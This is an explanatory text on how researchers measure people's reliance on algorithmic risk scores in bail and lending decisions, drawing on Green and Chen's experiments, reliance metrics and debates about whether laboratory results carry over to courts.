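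### Asking before and after, or comparing separate groups

The formula requires the person's own estimate. Researchers can ask the same person for an estimate before and after the advice, or they can show the advice to one group and use the average answer of a separate, unaided group in place of each person's own estimate.

With separate groups, influence is meaningful only as an average. Suppose unaided people put a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, and the algorithm's estimate is 60. Two participants see that estimate and ignore it. One says 50 and the other says 10, just as they would have without help. The formula gives them influences of 0.67 and −0.67, although the algorithm influenced neither of them. These errors cancel out in the average of a large group.

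Asking twice avoids this problem but can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Writing down an answer first may make people think harder, or make them reluctant to move. Green and Chen could check for such changes because they ran both designs. They scored each prediction as one minus the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so that higher was better:

| | Unaided group | Asked twice: first answer | Asked twice: final answer |
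|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| Borrowers | 0.757 | 0.799 | 0.813 |

The first answers were already better than the unaided group's, even though participants gave them before seeing the algorithm's estimate for that case. They accounted for about 70 percent of the total improvement in answers about defendants, and 75 percent for borrowers. Green and Chen think participants had learned from seeing the algorithm's estimates in earlier cases. Comparing only first and final answers would have missed most of the benefit.

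The best design depends on the workplace. If a court gives judges the algorithm's score together with the case file, an experiment that asks participants for their own judgement before showing them the score tests a different procedure. That experiment is appropriate if the court is willing to require judges to record a view first. In either case, an unaided group is worth including, because without one researchers can't tell whether participants' first answers are the same as they would be without the algorithm.

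### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions have no halfway point between the advice and a person's own judgement, so researchers count cases instead. In the earlier example, a judge working alone would decide 70 of 100 cases correctly, and the algorithm is right in 80. They agree in 70 cases and are right in 60 of those. In the 30 disagreements, the algorithm is right in 20 and the judge in 10. Suppose the judge decides first, sees the recommendation, and switches in 15 of the 30 disagreements. The algorithm is right in 11 of those 15 and wrong in 4.

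The judge's final decisions match the algorithm's in 85 of 100 cases, an agreement rate of 85 percent. In 70 of those 85 cases, the judge had already made the same decision before seeing the recommendation. The judge initially disagreed with the algorithm in 30 cases and switched in 15 of them, a switching rate of 50 percent. Neither rate depends on whether the advice was right.

Two further measures do: over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Unfortunately, researchers calculate them in different ways. Here are three ways to calculate them for the same judge:

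| Cases counted | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the advice was wrong (or right) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Only disagreements where the advice was wrong (or right) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| All disagreements | 4 of 30 (13%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The judge seems far too trusting in the first row and too sceptical in the last. The first row includes ten cases where the judge and the algorithm made the same mistake independently, which is hardly evidence of reliance. The second row is the most informative because it covers only cases where the advice could have changed the decision, and it separates right advice from wrong. Researchers often report it the other way round, as "relative AI reliance" (the judge switched to right advice in 11 of 20 disagreements) and "relative self-reliance" (the judge resisted wrong advice in 6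 of 10).

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* shows that researchers have not settled on how to define or measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies it reviews, 10 define it more or less as in the first row and 10 as in the second, while 2 assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Sixteen studies report accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. This imbalance is a problem for research on courts, where overrides are common and there is little sign of over-reliance. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants answered before and after seeing the advice, because most of these measures require an initial answer. The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measurement in the field as a whole is probably less rigorous.

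Twenty of the studies also used questionnaires, for example about trust or confidence. The answers can help explain behaviour but cannot replace measuring it, because a person may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

All these counts are made with hindsight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's own answer and the algorithm's. It defines the reliance level as the probability of choosing the algorithm's answer when the two differ. For the judge in the example, this is 15/30, or 50 percent.

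Suppose the 30 disagreements are of two recognisable kinds. In 20, the file contains nothing important beyond the facts the algorithm used, and the algorithm is right in 18. In the other 10, the police affidavit adds something important, and the algorithm is right in only 2. A rational judge would follow the algorithm in the 20 and their own view in the 10, which gives a reliance level of 67 percent. This judge would still follow wrong advice twice and reject right advice twice, because nothing in the files would distinguish those cases from others of the same kind.

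Guo and colleagues then compare four scores:

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the better of judge alone and algorithm alone | 80 |
| Benchmark: the rational judge | 86 |
| A rational judge who must follow the algorithm in exactly 15 disagreements | 82 |
| The actual judge | 77 |

The third row describes a rational judge limited to 15 switches, who would make them all among the 20 cases where the algorithm is usually right and would average 82 correct decisions. The gap between 86 and 82 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the algorithm too rarely. The gap between 82 and 77 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 6 correct decisions that separate the benchmark from the baseline, which gives 0.67 and 0.83.

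Telling the judge how accurate the algorithm is overall might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, the judge needs help recognising which recommendations to doubt, such as a list of the facts the algorithm did not have. But a change that reduces one loss will probably affect the other, as Guo and colleagues admit.

Guo and colleagues measure losses by payoff, so relying on the algorithm far too much or too little causes only a small loss when the algorithm and the person are almost equally likely to be right.

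Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did rely on it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so telling people to trust it less would not have helped much.

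In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity.

In the third experiment, the closest to a court setting, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict re-arrest. Some participants saw the algorithm's estimate immediately, and others gave their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have improved their overall level of reliance on the algorithm, but not their judgement of when to rely on it.

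The benchmark is hard to estimate because, when every case file is different, the data cannot show how often the algorithm is right for files exactly like a given one. The main reanalyses treat the observed outcomes as if a rational person could have known them, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculations after grouping similar cases, which sets it too low, and reached the same conclusions.

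The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the advised one, so it does not cover a judge who revises an estimate from 30 percent to 45 percent. It also requires a record of what the person would have decided alone. Experimenters can ask participants for this, but court files rarely contain it.

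## Running a laboratory experiment and reading its results

Green and Chen ran three online experiments on risk scores between 2018 and 2020 and published them from 2019 to 2021. Like anyone who tests a risk score in the laboratory, they had to find cases with known outcomes, pay people in a way that rewards honest answers, and distinguish better predictions from better decisions.

### Building the task

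For the 2018 experiment, Green and Chen started with US Department of Justice records of felony defendants in 40 large counties. They kept 47,141 black and white defendants whom a court had released before trial, because only released defendants could fail to return to court. About 30 percent had a violation, defined as missing a hearing or being arrested again before trial.

Green and Chen trained a model to predict violations from age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.67, which means that if you pick at random one defendant who violated and one who did not, the model gives the violator the higher score 67 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. An AUC of 0.67 is mediocre, but tools that courts use, including the PSA, do about as well, and Green and Chen wanted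 a realistic model, not the best possible one.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks defendants. If a model halved every estimate, its AUC would stay the same, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would be badly misled. Green and Chen therefore also checked whether the model was calibrated, for example whether about 30 percent of the defendants it rated at 30 percent went on to violate.

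The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk. Each read a tutorial, passed a test on it, and then read short profiles of 25 defendants from a pool of 500. The profiles gave the facts the model used, plus race and gender. Participants estimated each defendant's chance of a violation, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see or not see the model's estimates. After excluding people who failed an attention check or needed more than three attempts at the test, Green and Chen had 554 participants and 13,850 predictions.

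### The Brier score

Participants earned $2 for taking part and up to $2 more for accuracy. For each prediction they got 8 cents multiplied by

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The squared gap is called the Brier score.

This is a proper scoring rule, so people maximize their expected reward by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the risk is *p* and answers *q* can expect a reward of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². The last term is the penalty for answering something other than *p*. Someone who believes the risk is 30 percent can expect 0.79 for answering 30 percent, 0.75 for answering 50 percent, and 0.70 for answering 0.

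| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false positive here is a prediction above the 50 percent threshold for a defendant who did not violate. Seeing the score improved participants' results on both measures, but they still did worse than the model, whose estimates they could have copied. Over their 25 cases, 24 percent of them beat the model and 64 percent did worse. The ten participants who said they simply followed the score earned more on average than those who described any other strategy.

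The incentive was honest but weak. The difference between 0.756 and 0.786 was worth 6 cents over the whole task.

### Two measures of disparate interactions

Green and Chen reported two differences by race, which are easy to confuse.

The 25.9 percent figure is how much more the score influenced predictions for black defendants than for white defendants when it was higher than the unaided group's average prediction for the same defendant. Green and Chen measured that influence as 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower than the average, its influence was about 0.6 for both.

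The difference in predicted risk is small. Where the score raised predictions, it did so by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. When the predictions for each defendant are averaged, chance could plausibly explain that gap (p = 0.076). Counting every prediction separately gives a similar gap and much stronger statistical evidence (p = 0.003), but it treats 25 answers from one person as if they came from 25 people.

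Participants predicted a higher risk than the model in 30.0 percent of cases with black defendants and 22.0 percent of cases with white defendants. The 36.4 percent figure is the relative difference between these two rates. Participants predicted a lower risk than the model more often for white defendants.

This second measure does not use the unaided group, so it cannot show that the score caused the difference. Suppose the model rates two defendants at 40 percent, and a participant working alone would have put the black defendant at 60 percent and the white defendant at 40. If the participant moves halfway towards the score in both cases, the answers are 50 and 40. Only the black defendant's answer is above the model's score, even though the participant responded to the score in the same way for both defendants.

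Green and Chen also looked for the source of each difference. Race itself was associated with how much the score raised participants' predictions. It had no significant association with participants' departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for other facts, such as earlier arrests, which were more common among the black defendants. Participants seem to have raised their risk estimates for criminal records that were already included in the model's score.

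The score closed about 59 percent of the gap in average reward between unaided participants and the model for both black and white defendants, so an evaluator who looked only at improvement by race would have found no problem.

### Six ways to present a score

The 2019 experiment tested whether a different presentation would help. Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people to predict violations by defendants and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on loans from the company Lending Club. Each participant judged 40 cases under one of six conditions:

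- **Baseline:** the profile alone.
- **Score:** the profile and the model's estimate.
- **Default:** the same, with the model's estimate already filled in as the answer.
- **Update:** a prediction from the profile alone, then a second one after seeing the estimate.
- **Explanation:** the estimate and the facts that pushed it up or down.
- **Feedback:** the estimate and, after each prediction, the true outcome.

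To compare conditions, Green and Chen calculated how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each one covered:

gain = (condition − baseline) / (algorithm − baseline)

For loans, the average reward was 0.757 at baseline, 0.802 with the score and 0.823 for the model. The gain from showing the score was (0.802 − 0.757) / (0.823 − 0.757) = 0.68. A gain of 0 means no improvement, 1 means matching the model, and anything above 1 would be complementarity. The same improvement in reward gives a larger gain when the baseline is closer to the model's reward.

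For comparison, the last row below gives the gain for someone who ignores every profile and always answers 30 percent. This gain can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Gain, defendants | Gain, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Update | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Feedback | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Always answering 30 percent | about 0.58 | about 0.74 |

The fixed answer does well because it is close to the average risk in both settings, where 32 percent of the defendants violated and 26 percent of the borrowers defaulted. It scores better than people who saw the model's estimate for each case. Much of the benefit of a score in these experiments may have come from teaching people roughly how common bad outcomes are, rather than from helping them tell one case from another. Evaluators who use the Brier score should report what a fixed answer would earn.

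This would also help explain why deciding first worked. Most of the improvement in the Update condition was already in people's first answers, which improved sharply after a single case for loans and gradually over the 40 cases for defendants. After one case, people can see that the model's estimates are lower than they expected, but they can't have learned much about which borrowers default. Update's advantage over simply showing the score was statistically significant but small, at 0.008 points of reward for defendants and 0.011 for loans.

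The Update condition also had the smallest differences by race. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, the gap in the score's influence between black and white defendants was 0.07, compared with 0.38 in the Score condition. Part of that difference may come from how influence was measured, because Green and Chen used each person's own first answer as the starting point in Update and the baseline group's average elsewhere. A first answer that was harsher on black defendants would not count as influence. But the gap in average departures from the model, which does not depend on a starting point, was also smaller in Update, at 0.6 percentage points compared with 2.3.

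Feedback made predictions worse because outcomes are all or nothing. A defendant with a 30 percent risk either violated or did not, and many participants responded by making all-or-nothing predictions too. After the first case, predictions of 0 percent became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. The Brier score penalizes such predictions heavily, as the earlier example of a 30 percent belief showed. In the defendant task, 43 percent of first predictions matched the model's, compared with an average of 26 percent for the rest. A summary after many cases, such as "of the 20 people you rated at 30 percent, 6 violated", might teach people more, but Green and Chen did not test one.

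Neither explanations nor filling in the answer in advance improved predictions. Still, presentation mattered about as much as a moderate change in the model. Green and Chen estimated that switching from the Feedback condition to the Update condition had the same effect as making the model 3.4 percent more accurate for defendants and 4.3 percent more accurate for loans.

### Judging one's own accuracy and the algorithm's

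After the task, participants rated their confidence in their decisions and the accuracy of the algorithm. In 2018, participants who were more confident had done worse. In 2019, Green and Chen tested the link between confidence and performance in five conditions for each of the two tasks. More confident participants did worse in two of these ten cases and did not do better in any. In three of the ten cases, participants rated the algorithm as less accurate when it had done better on their decisions, and in the other seven there was no clear link between their ratings and its performance.

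Green and Chen conclude that it is unrealistic to expect judges to notice when a score is wrong. Their experiments do not show why participants failed, but the design suggests two likely reasons.

Only participants in the Feedback condition learned any outcomes. The others could judge the algorithm only by whether its estimates seemed sensible, which mostly means whether those estimates agreed with their own.

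The differences in the algorithm's accuracy were also largely due to chance. Everyone doing the same task saw the same model, and its measured accuracy varied only because each person got a different random set of cases. In 2018, its average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. Participants would have had to notice how well the model happened to do on their 25 cases, generally without seeing any of the outcomes. A fairer test would give different people models of different quality and tell them how the cases turned out.

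The test of whether people relied more on better estimates has a similar flaw. Green and Chen scored each estimate against what later happened, so a 30 percent risk estimate counted as good for a defendant who complied and poor for one who did not, even when nothing in their profiles could have told them apart. People relied more on the more accurate estimates in one of ten tests, relied less on them in three, and showed no clear pattern in six.

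The finding about confidence is harder to explain away, because some participants really did predict better than others.

### Separating predictions from decisions

In the first two experiments, participants only made predictions. A judge must also decide how much risk justifies detention, and a risk score could change that judgement as well as the prediction. Earlier researchers had shown that a score changes the sentences people choose in simulated cases, but they could not tell whether it changed people's estimates of the risk or made them give risk more weight.

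Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the two. In May 2020 they ran an experiment with 2,140 participants. About half considered defendants, and the rest considered applicants for government home improvement loans. Green and Chen randomly assigned each person to see a score or not, and to either predict risks or make decisions (to release or detain, or to approve or reject). Nobody did both tasks, because asking people to estimate risk might make them think more about it when they decide.

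Green and Chen therefore had to borrow the risk that decision-makers perceived from the people who made predictions. If participants who saw the score put a defendant at 40 percent on average, Green and Chen assumed that decision-makers who saw the score did too. They then modelled how the chance of detention rose with perceived risk *r*, measured in tens of percentage points:

- without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*r*
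- with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of detention to the chance of release. The line is steeper with the score than without it, so participants who saw the score treated differences in risk as more important. If the score changed only predictions, the two lines would be the same. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, the chance of detention is about 28 percent without the score and 22 percent with it. At a perceived risk of 60 percent, those figures are about 70 and 79 percent.

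For loans, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7 to 18.8 percent.

The paper's best-known figures, 1.9 percent and 8.3 percent, come from simulations based on these models. Each is the difference, in percentage points, between a simulation in which seeing the score changes only people's predictions and one in which it also changes how they weigh risk.

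The gap between black and white defendants' detention rates was 5.6 points in the first world and 7.5 in the second, a difference of 1.9. The gap widened because the change in weighing lowered detention for both groups, but by more for white defendants (4.9 points) than for black defendants (3.0 points).

For loans, people rejected 14.9 percent of applications in the first world and 23.2 percent in the second, a difference of 8.3 points. With no score, the simulated rate was 22.2 percent. Compared with having no score, then, the score cut lending by only about 1 point, whereas better predictions alone would have raised it by about 7. In the experiment itself, rejections rose from 22.1 percent without the score to 23.1 percent with it, a change that could be due to chance.

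This analysis depends on risk estimates borrowed from people who made predictions. On average, they put the risk of default at 38.5 percent without the score and 24.3 percent with it. The score may have had such a large effect because they had to enter a number while looking at one. If people who made decisions glanced at the score but still believed that the risk was well above it, they would reject as many applicants as they would without it, and the analysis would wrongly count this as extra caution. Green and Chen say their data rule out another explanation, that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates, but they acknowledge that they could not measure decision-makers' perceptions directly.

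Asking another group for both a prediction and a decision would help check the assumption, though it might influence their answers. The loan results are good evidence that better predictions do not automatically change decisions, but weaker evidence about why.

### How the results compare with other experiments

People in Green and Chen's first two experiments predicted better with the algorithm than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, found the same pattern on average where the AI alone was better than people alone. The review is separate evidence because it covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which excludes Green and Chen's first two papers.

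The review expresses each result as a difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale. Against the better of person and AI alone, the result depended heavily on which of them was stronger:

| Stronger alone | Number of results | Combination against the stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | +0.46 |

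An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which the review describes, shows both patterns with AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The initial gap between the person and the AI probably matters too, because the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed. Someone who is already better than the AI needs only a little useful advice to outperform both the AI and their own unaided work, while someone who is much worse can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI alone, which counts as a loss.

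Experiments like Green and Chen's fall into the least promising categories in the review. Compared with the stronger of the human or the algorithm alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.59 for simple statistical models and about zero for deep learning. For tasks with a numerical answer it was −0.81, though only 24 results were of that kind. These categories overlap, so the review cannot show which feature matters.

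The review's averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because 98 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. The benefit of people working with an algorithm, compared with people working alone, may also be exaggerated, because the review found signs that studies reporting a benefit are more likely to be published. It found no such signs for the comparison with whichever of the person or the algorithm did better alone.

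The 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the overall pattern but not every detail. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference, and crowd workers did about as well as other participants. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, and crowd workers gained less than others. Neither analysis can show that these features caused the differences, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with only small checks by people. But if crowd workers do benefit less, laboratory experiments, which usually recruit them, could underestimate how useful a tool would be to staff.

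### What these experiments could not test

Because Green and Chen randomly assigned who saw the score, they can conclude that it changed these participants' answers on these tasks. They avoid claiming that it would change judges' decisions in the same way, since judges have more expertise and may be less willing to take advice.

Green and Chen list other limits. The experiments were too short to show how people's use of a score changes over months. Race appeared only as a word in the profile, whereas a judge sees a face and a name, so bias in court could be stronger. A series of predictions also leaves out much of what the law requires, such as a defendant's right to hear and challenge the case against them. They warn that their method may therefore overstate the importance of accuracy.

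Apart from race and gender, participants had no information about a defendant that the model did not have, so they had almost no chance of complementarity. To protect privacy, the 2019 experiment also used only defendants whose displayed facts matched those of at least two other people in the records. This excluded the most unusual defendants, for whom human judgement is supposed to be most valuable. The experiments therefore fairly test whether people can improve on a model by rereading its inputs, but they hardly test whether a judge with other information could.

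Green and Chen see experiments with lay people as an early stage of testing, to be followed by experiments with professionals and then studies of real use. Lay experiments are quick and cheap, and they can reveal a problem before a government adopts a tool. They think a government should have to produce such evidence before it gives officials a risk score.

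## Checking whether a laboratory result will carry over

A court with results from an experiment like Green and Chen's might want to know what would change if its own judges replaced the participants. Economists have argued about this kind of question for years, mostly over experiments in which volunteers share small sums of money.

### Direction and size

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that five things besides money influence behaviour in the laboratory and often differ outside it: moral concerns, how closely other people are watching, the context, who chooses to take part, and the stakes. In their model, a person who takes action *a* gets a payoff of

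*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes are *v*, the strength of the social norm against the action is *n*, and *s* is the degree of scrutiny. The model helps to predict which way an experiment will mislead. People who know that a researcher is watching them share money will probably be more generous than they would be in private, because *s* is higher.

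Bail decisions, by contrast, get more scrutiny in court than in the laboratory, so *M* is close to zero in the experiment and large in the courtroom. A crowd worker answers alone and harms nobody, whereas a judge decides in open court about someone who may go to jail.

The economist Colin Camerer replied that such differences affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can redesign an experiment to resemble the setting they care about. According to *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015), he also argued that researchers need results that carry over when they want to forecast a policy's effect in a particular place, but not when they are testing a general principle. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree about general principles, which they say ought to hold in other places with similar features. But they think most experiments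 only have to get the direction of an effect right, and they note that Levitt and List accept that the direction often carries over.

A framework by Falk and Heckman shows why the direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size. In it, an outcome *Y* depends on all its causes, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ). An experiment changes *X*₁, such as whether people see a score, and holds the other causes at their laboratory values. The size of the effect carries over if the other causes do not alter it and each further unit of *X*₁ changes *Y* by the same amount. The direction carries over if increasing *X*₁ always moves *Y* the same way and the other causes do not reverse the effect.

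Many questions about algorithmic advice depend on the sizes of quantities, such as how accurate people are without the advice. Suppose participants in an experiment get 70 of 100 decisions right alone, the algorithm gets 80, and participants who move halfway towards its advice get 75. Judges who know more about the defendants might get 84 right alone, and moving halfway towards the advice could lower that to 82. The tendency to move towards the advice would have carried over from the laboratory, but it would have made the judges less accurate, whereas it made the participants more accurate.

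Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed social science experiments that ran in parallel in the laboratory and the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73, so the larger effects in the laboratory tended to be the larger ones in the field. They warn, though, that the ad hoc way researchers construct such comparisons may distort the figure. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* covers 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses in psychology. Laboratory results about work and organisations predicted field results most reliably, while effects from social psychology most often changed direction. Because reliability varies this much between subfields, an evaluator can't apply a standard discount to laboratory results.

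In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that economists need more field experiments that bridge the lab and the field before they can draw strong conclusions. List (2026) still defends lab experiments in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, arguing that without experiments, economists would have had to rely on naturally occurring data.

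### Who decides

Professionals may know more than crowd workers about the people they assess, so their unaided judgements should be better and the algorithm should improve them less. They may also be more confident in their own judgement and so rely less on the algorithm's advice. To test whether the groups differ in these ways, researchers have to give both the same task.

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of 541 crowd workers with those of 68 people with relevant training. The study was based on RisCanvi, a risk tool that the Justice Department of Catalonia has used since 2010. The trained group included 25 data scientists and data science students, 4 criminology students, and 39 professionals recruited through the Justice Department. Each participant read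 23 facts about each of 11 prisoners and predicted whether the prisoner would return to prison for a violent crime. Most participants then saw a statistical model's prediction and could revise their own.

Trained participants had an average AUC of 0.64 before seeing the model's prediction and 0.71 afterwards. In the second round of crowd workers, with the same set-up, one group improved from 0.58 to 0.67 and the other from 0.61 to 0.62. The model alone scored 0.75. Portela and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are not a good substitute for professionals.

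The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The data scientists' first answers were about as accurate as the prison experts', so knowledge of prisoners is unlikely to explain the advantage. Seventeen crowd workers who never saw the model had an average AUC of 0.65, which is no worse than that of the trained participants' first answers. Only 3 of the 11 prisoners reoffended, so each person's AUC depends on just 24 pairs of one prisoner who reoffended and one who did not. Ranking one more pair correctly raises it by about 0.04.

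The direction of the result is more useful. Both kinds of participant improved after seeing the model's prediction but still did worse than the model, as in Green and Chen's experiments.

The prison experts revised 37 percent of their predictions after receiving advice, compared with about 26 percent for crowd workers and 13 percent for data scientists. Some of the experts wrongly believed that the advice came from the version of RisCanvi they used at work, which may have made them more willing to take it. In contrast, the national security forecasters in Logg and colleagues' experiments used advice less than lay people did. Lay people's use of advice also varies a good deal between experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

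In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment made judges less likely to send affluent defendants to jail or prison. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports that it also led judges to give poor defendants harsher sentences.

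The experiment had no lay group, so it can't show whether judges respond differently from other people, but it does show that experience as a judge does not prevent the kind of disparate interaction that Green and Chen found among crowd workers. Similarly, Kessler and Vesterlund cite a review of 13 studies in which professionals and students played standard laboratory games. The professionals behaved more as economic theory predicts than the students did in only one of those studies.

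### Pay and blame

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, but only 47 mentioned a bonus. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they chose. Kaur and colleagues worry that participants come to be motivated mainly by the money rather than by the imagined stakes of the decision.

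People with little to gain from accuracy will look for the easiest way to finish. If the score is already on the screen, they can copy it, so low pay should increase reliance. If they must answer before seeing the advice, low pay may instead make their first answers careless. Portela and colleagues suspect that this happened to one group in their second round, whose first answers scored 0.58, compared with 0.65 for people who expected no help. But that control group had only 17 people, and in Green and Chen's experiments the first answers were better than the unaided group's.

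The payment rule matters as well as the amount. Portela and colleagues offered crowd workers an extra £1 for an AUC above 0.7. Because AUC measures only how well predictions rank cases by risk, the bonus gave workers no reason to estimate the level of risk accurately.

Officials worry about blame more than about bonuses, and that worry can lead them to disregard an algorithm's advice or to follow it against their own judgment. Some judges have to win elections, and a judge who expects criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime may detain people regardless of their risk scores. If an agency disciplines staff for departing from its tool's advice, they will follow that advice even when they think it is wrong. An evaluator should find out which mistakes the institution punishes before predicting how its staff will differ from volunteers.

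Researchers can narrow the gap between laboratory and real-world behavior without putting anyone at risk. *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (Haduong, 2025) argues that participants behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they care about doing it well, and that simple changes to the setting, subject and incentives can help. Haduong also studied how performance pressure, which experiments usually leave out, affects how people use AI advice.

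### What people know and which cases they see

An experiment that leaves out information only the judge has will underestimate what judges contribute if that information is useful, and overestimate it if the information distracts them.

In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported that untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants under varied conditions. For some cases, participants saw either five facts about a person or those five plus ten more, on matters such as work and drug use. The additional facts improved a statistical model's ranking of the cases but hardly improved the participants' ranking. In one dataset of these cases, the half of people whom participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who reoffended,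 compared with 80 percent for the statistical model and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some judges may do better with information that the model lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Additional information about the cases made a machine learning model better at predicting these judges' decisions, but worse at predicting those of judges who underperformed. The better judges may have been picking out the relevant information. Extra information could therefore raise or lower the benefit of human judgement, depending on the judge.

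How common bad outcomes are also makes a large difference. Lin and colleagues counted how often people correctly predicted whether someone would be rearrested:

| | Rearrested for any crime | Rearrested for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested | 48% | 11% |
| People told each outcome | 64% | 83% |
| People not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

For any crime, people nearly matched COMPAS, as in the 2018 study. For violent crime, people who did not learn the outcomes did far worse, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right 89 percent of the time. An experiment in which half the cases end badly can therefore make unaided people look good, and so understate how much an algorithm would help where bad outcomes are rare. (Scientific American reported that researchers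 from the earlier study contested these results.)

Experimenters may also deliberately include many cases the algorithm gets wrong. Suppose people with advice decide correctly in 90 percent of cases where the algorithm is right and 30 percent where it is wrong. If the algorithm is wrong in half the cases shown, they get 60 percent right overall. If it is wrong in a fifth of real cases, they would get 78 percent right at the same two rates. Evaluators can make this correction when a study reports the two rates separately, but the rates may themselves change because people may trust an algorithm more when they see fewer mistakes.

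When an experiment uses few cases, the choice of each one matters. Portela and colleagues replaced two of the prisoners in their set after the first round, and the model's AUC on the set rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

### Length and pace

Participants often judge 20 to 50 cases in one sitting. If they get tired, they may check the advice less carefully, so long experiments could exaggerate over-reliance.

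Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to identify the occupations of 50 people from short biographies. An AI suggested an answer for each biography and was wrong on one in every five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

In the single session, participants accepted more wrong suggestions as they went on, with the fitted trend rising by about 13 percentage points from the first five biographies to the last five. They also spent less time on each biography. But splitting the work into shorter sessions did not clearly help. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter ones may have been just as tiresome. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether participants were getting tired or coming to trust the AI.

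Use of advice can also fall over time in the field, as it did when judges in Virginia used sentencing risk scores less as the years passed, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. A trend over half an hour therefore doesn't show how use will change over several years. It may be relevant to a single morning in a busy court, where a judge also decides one case after another.

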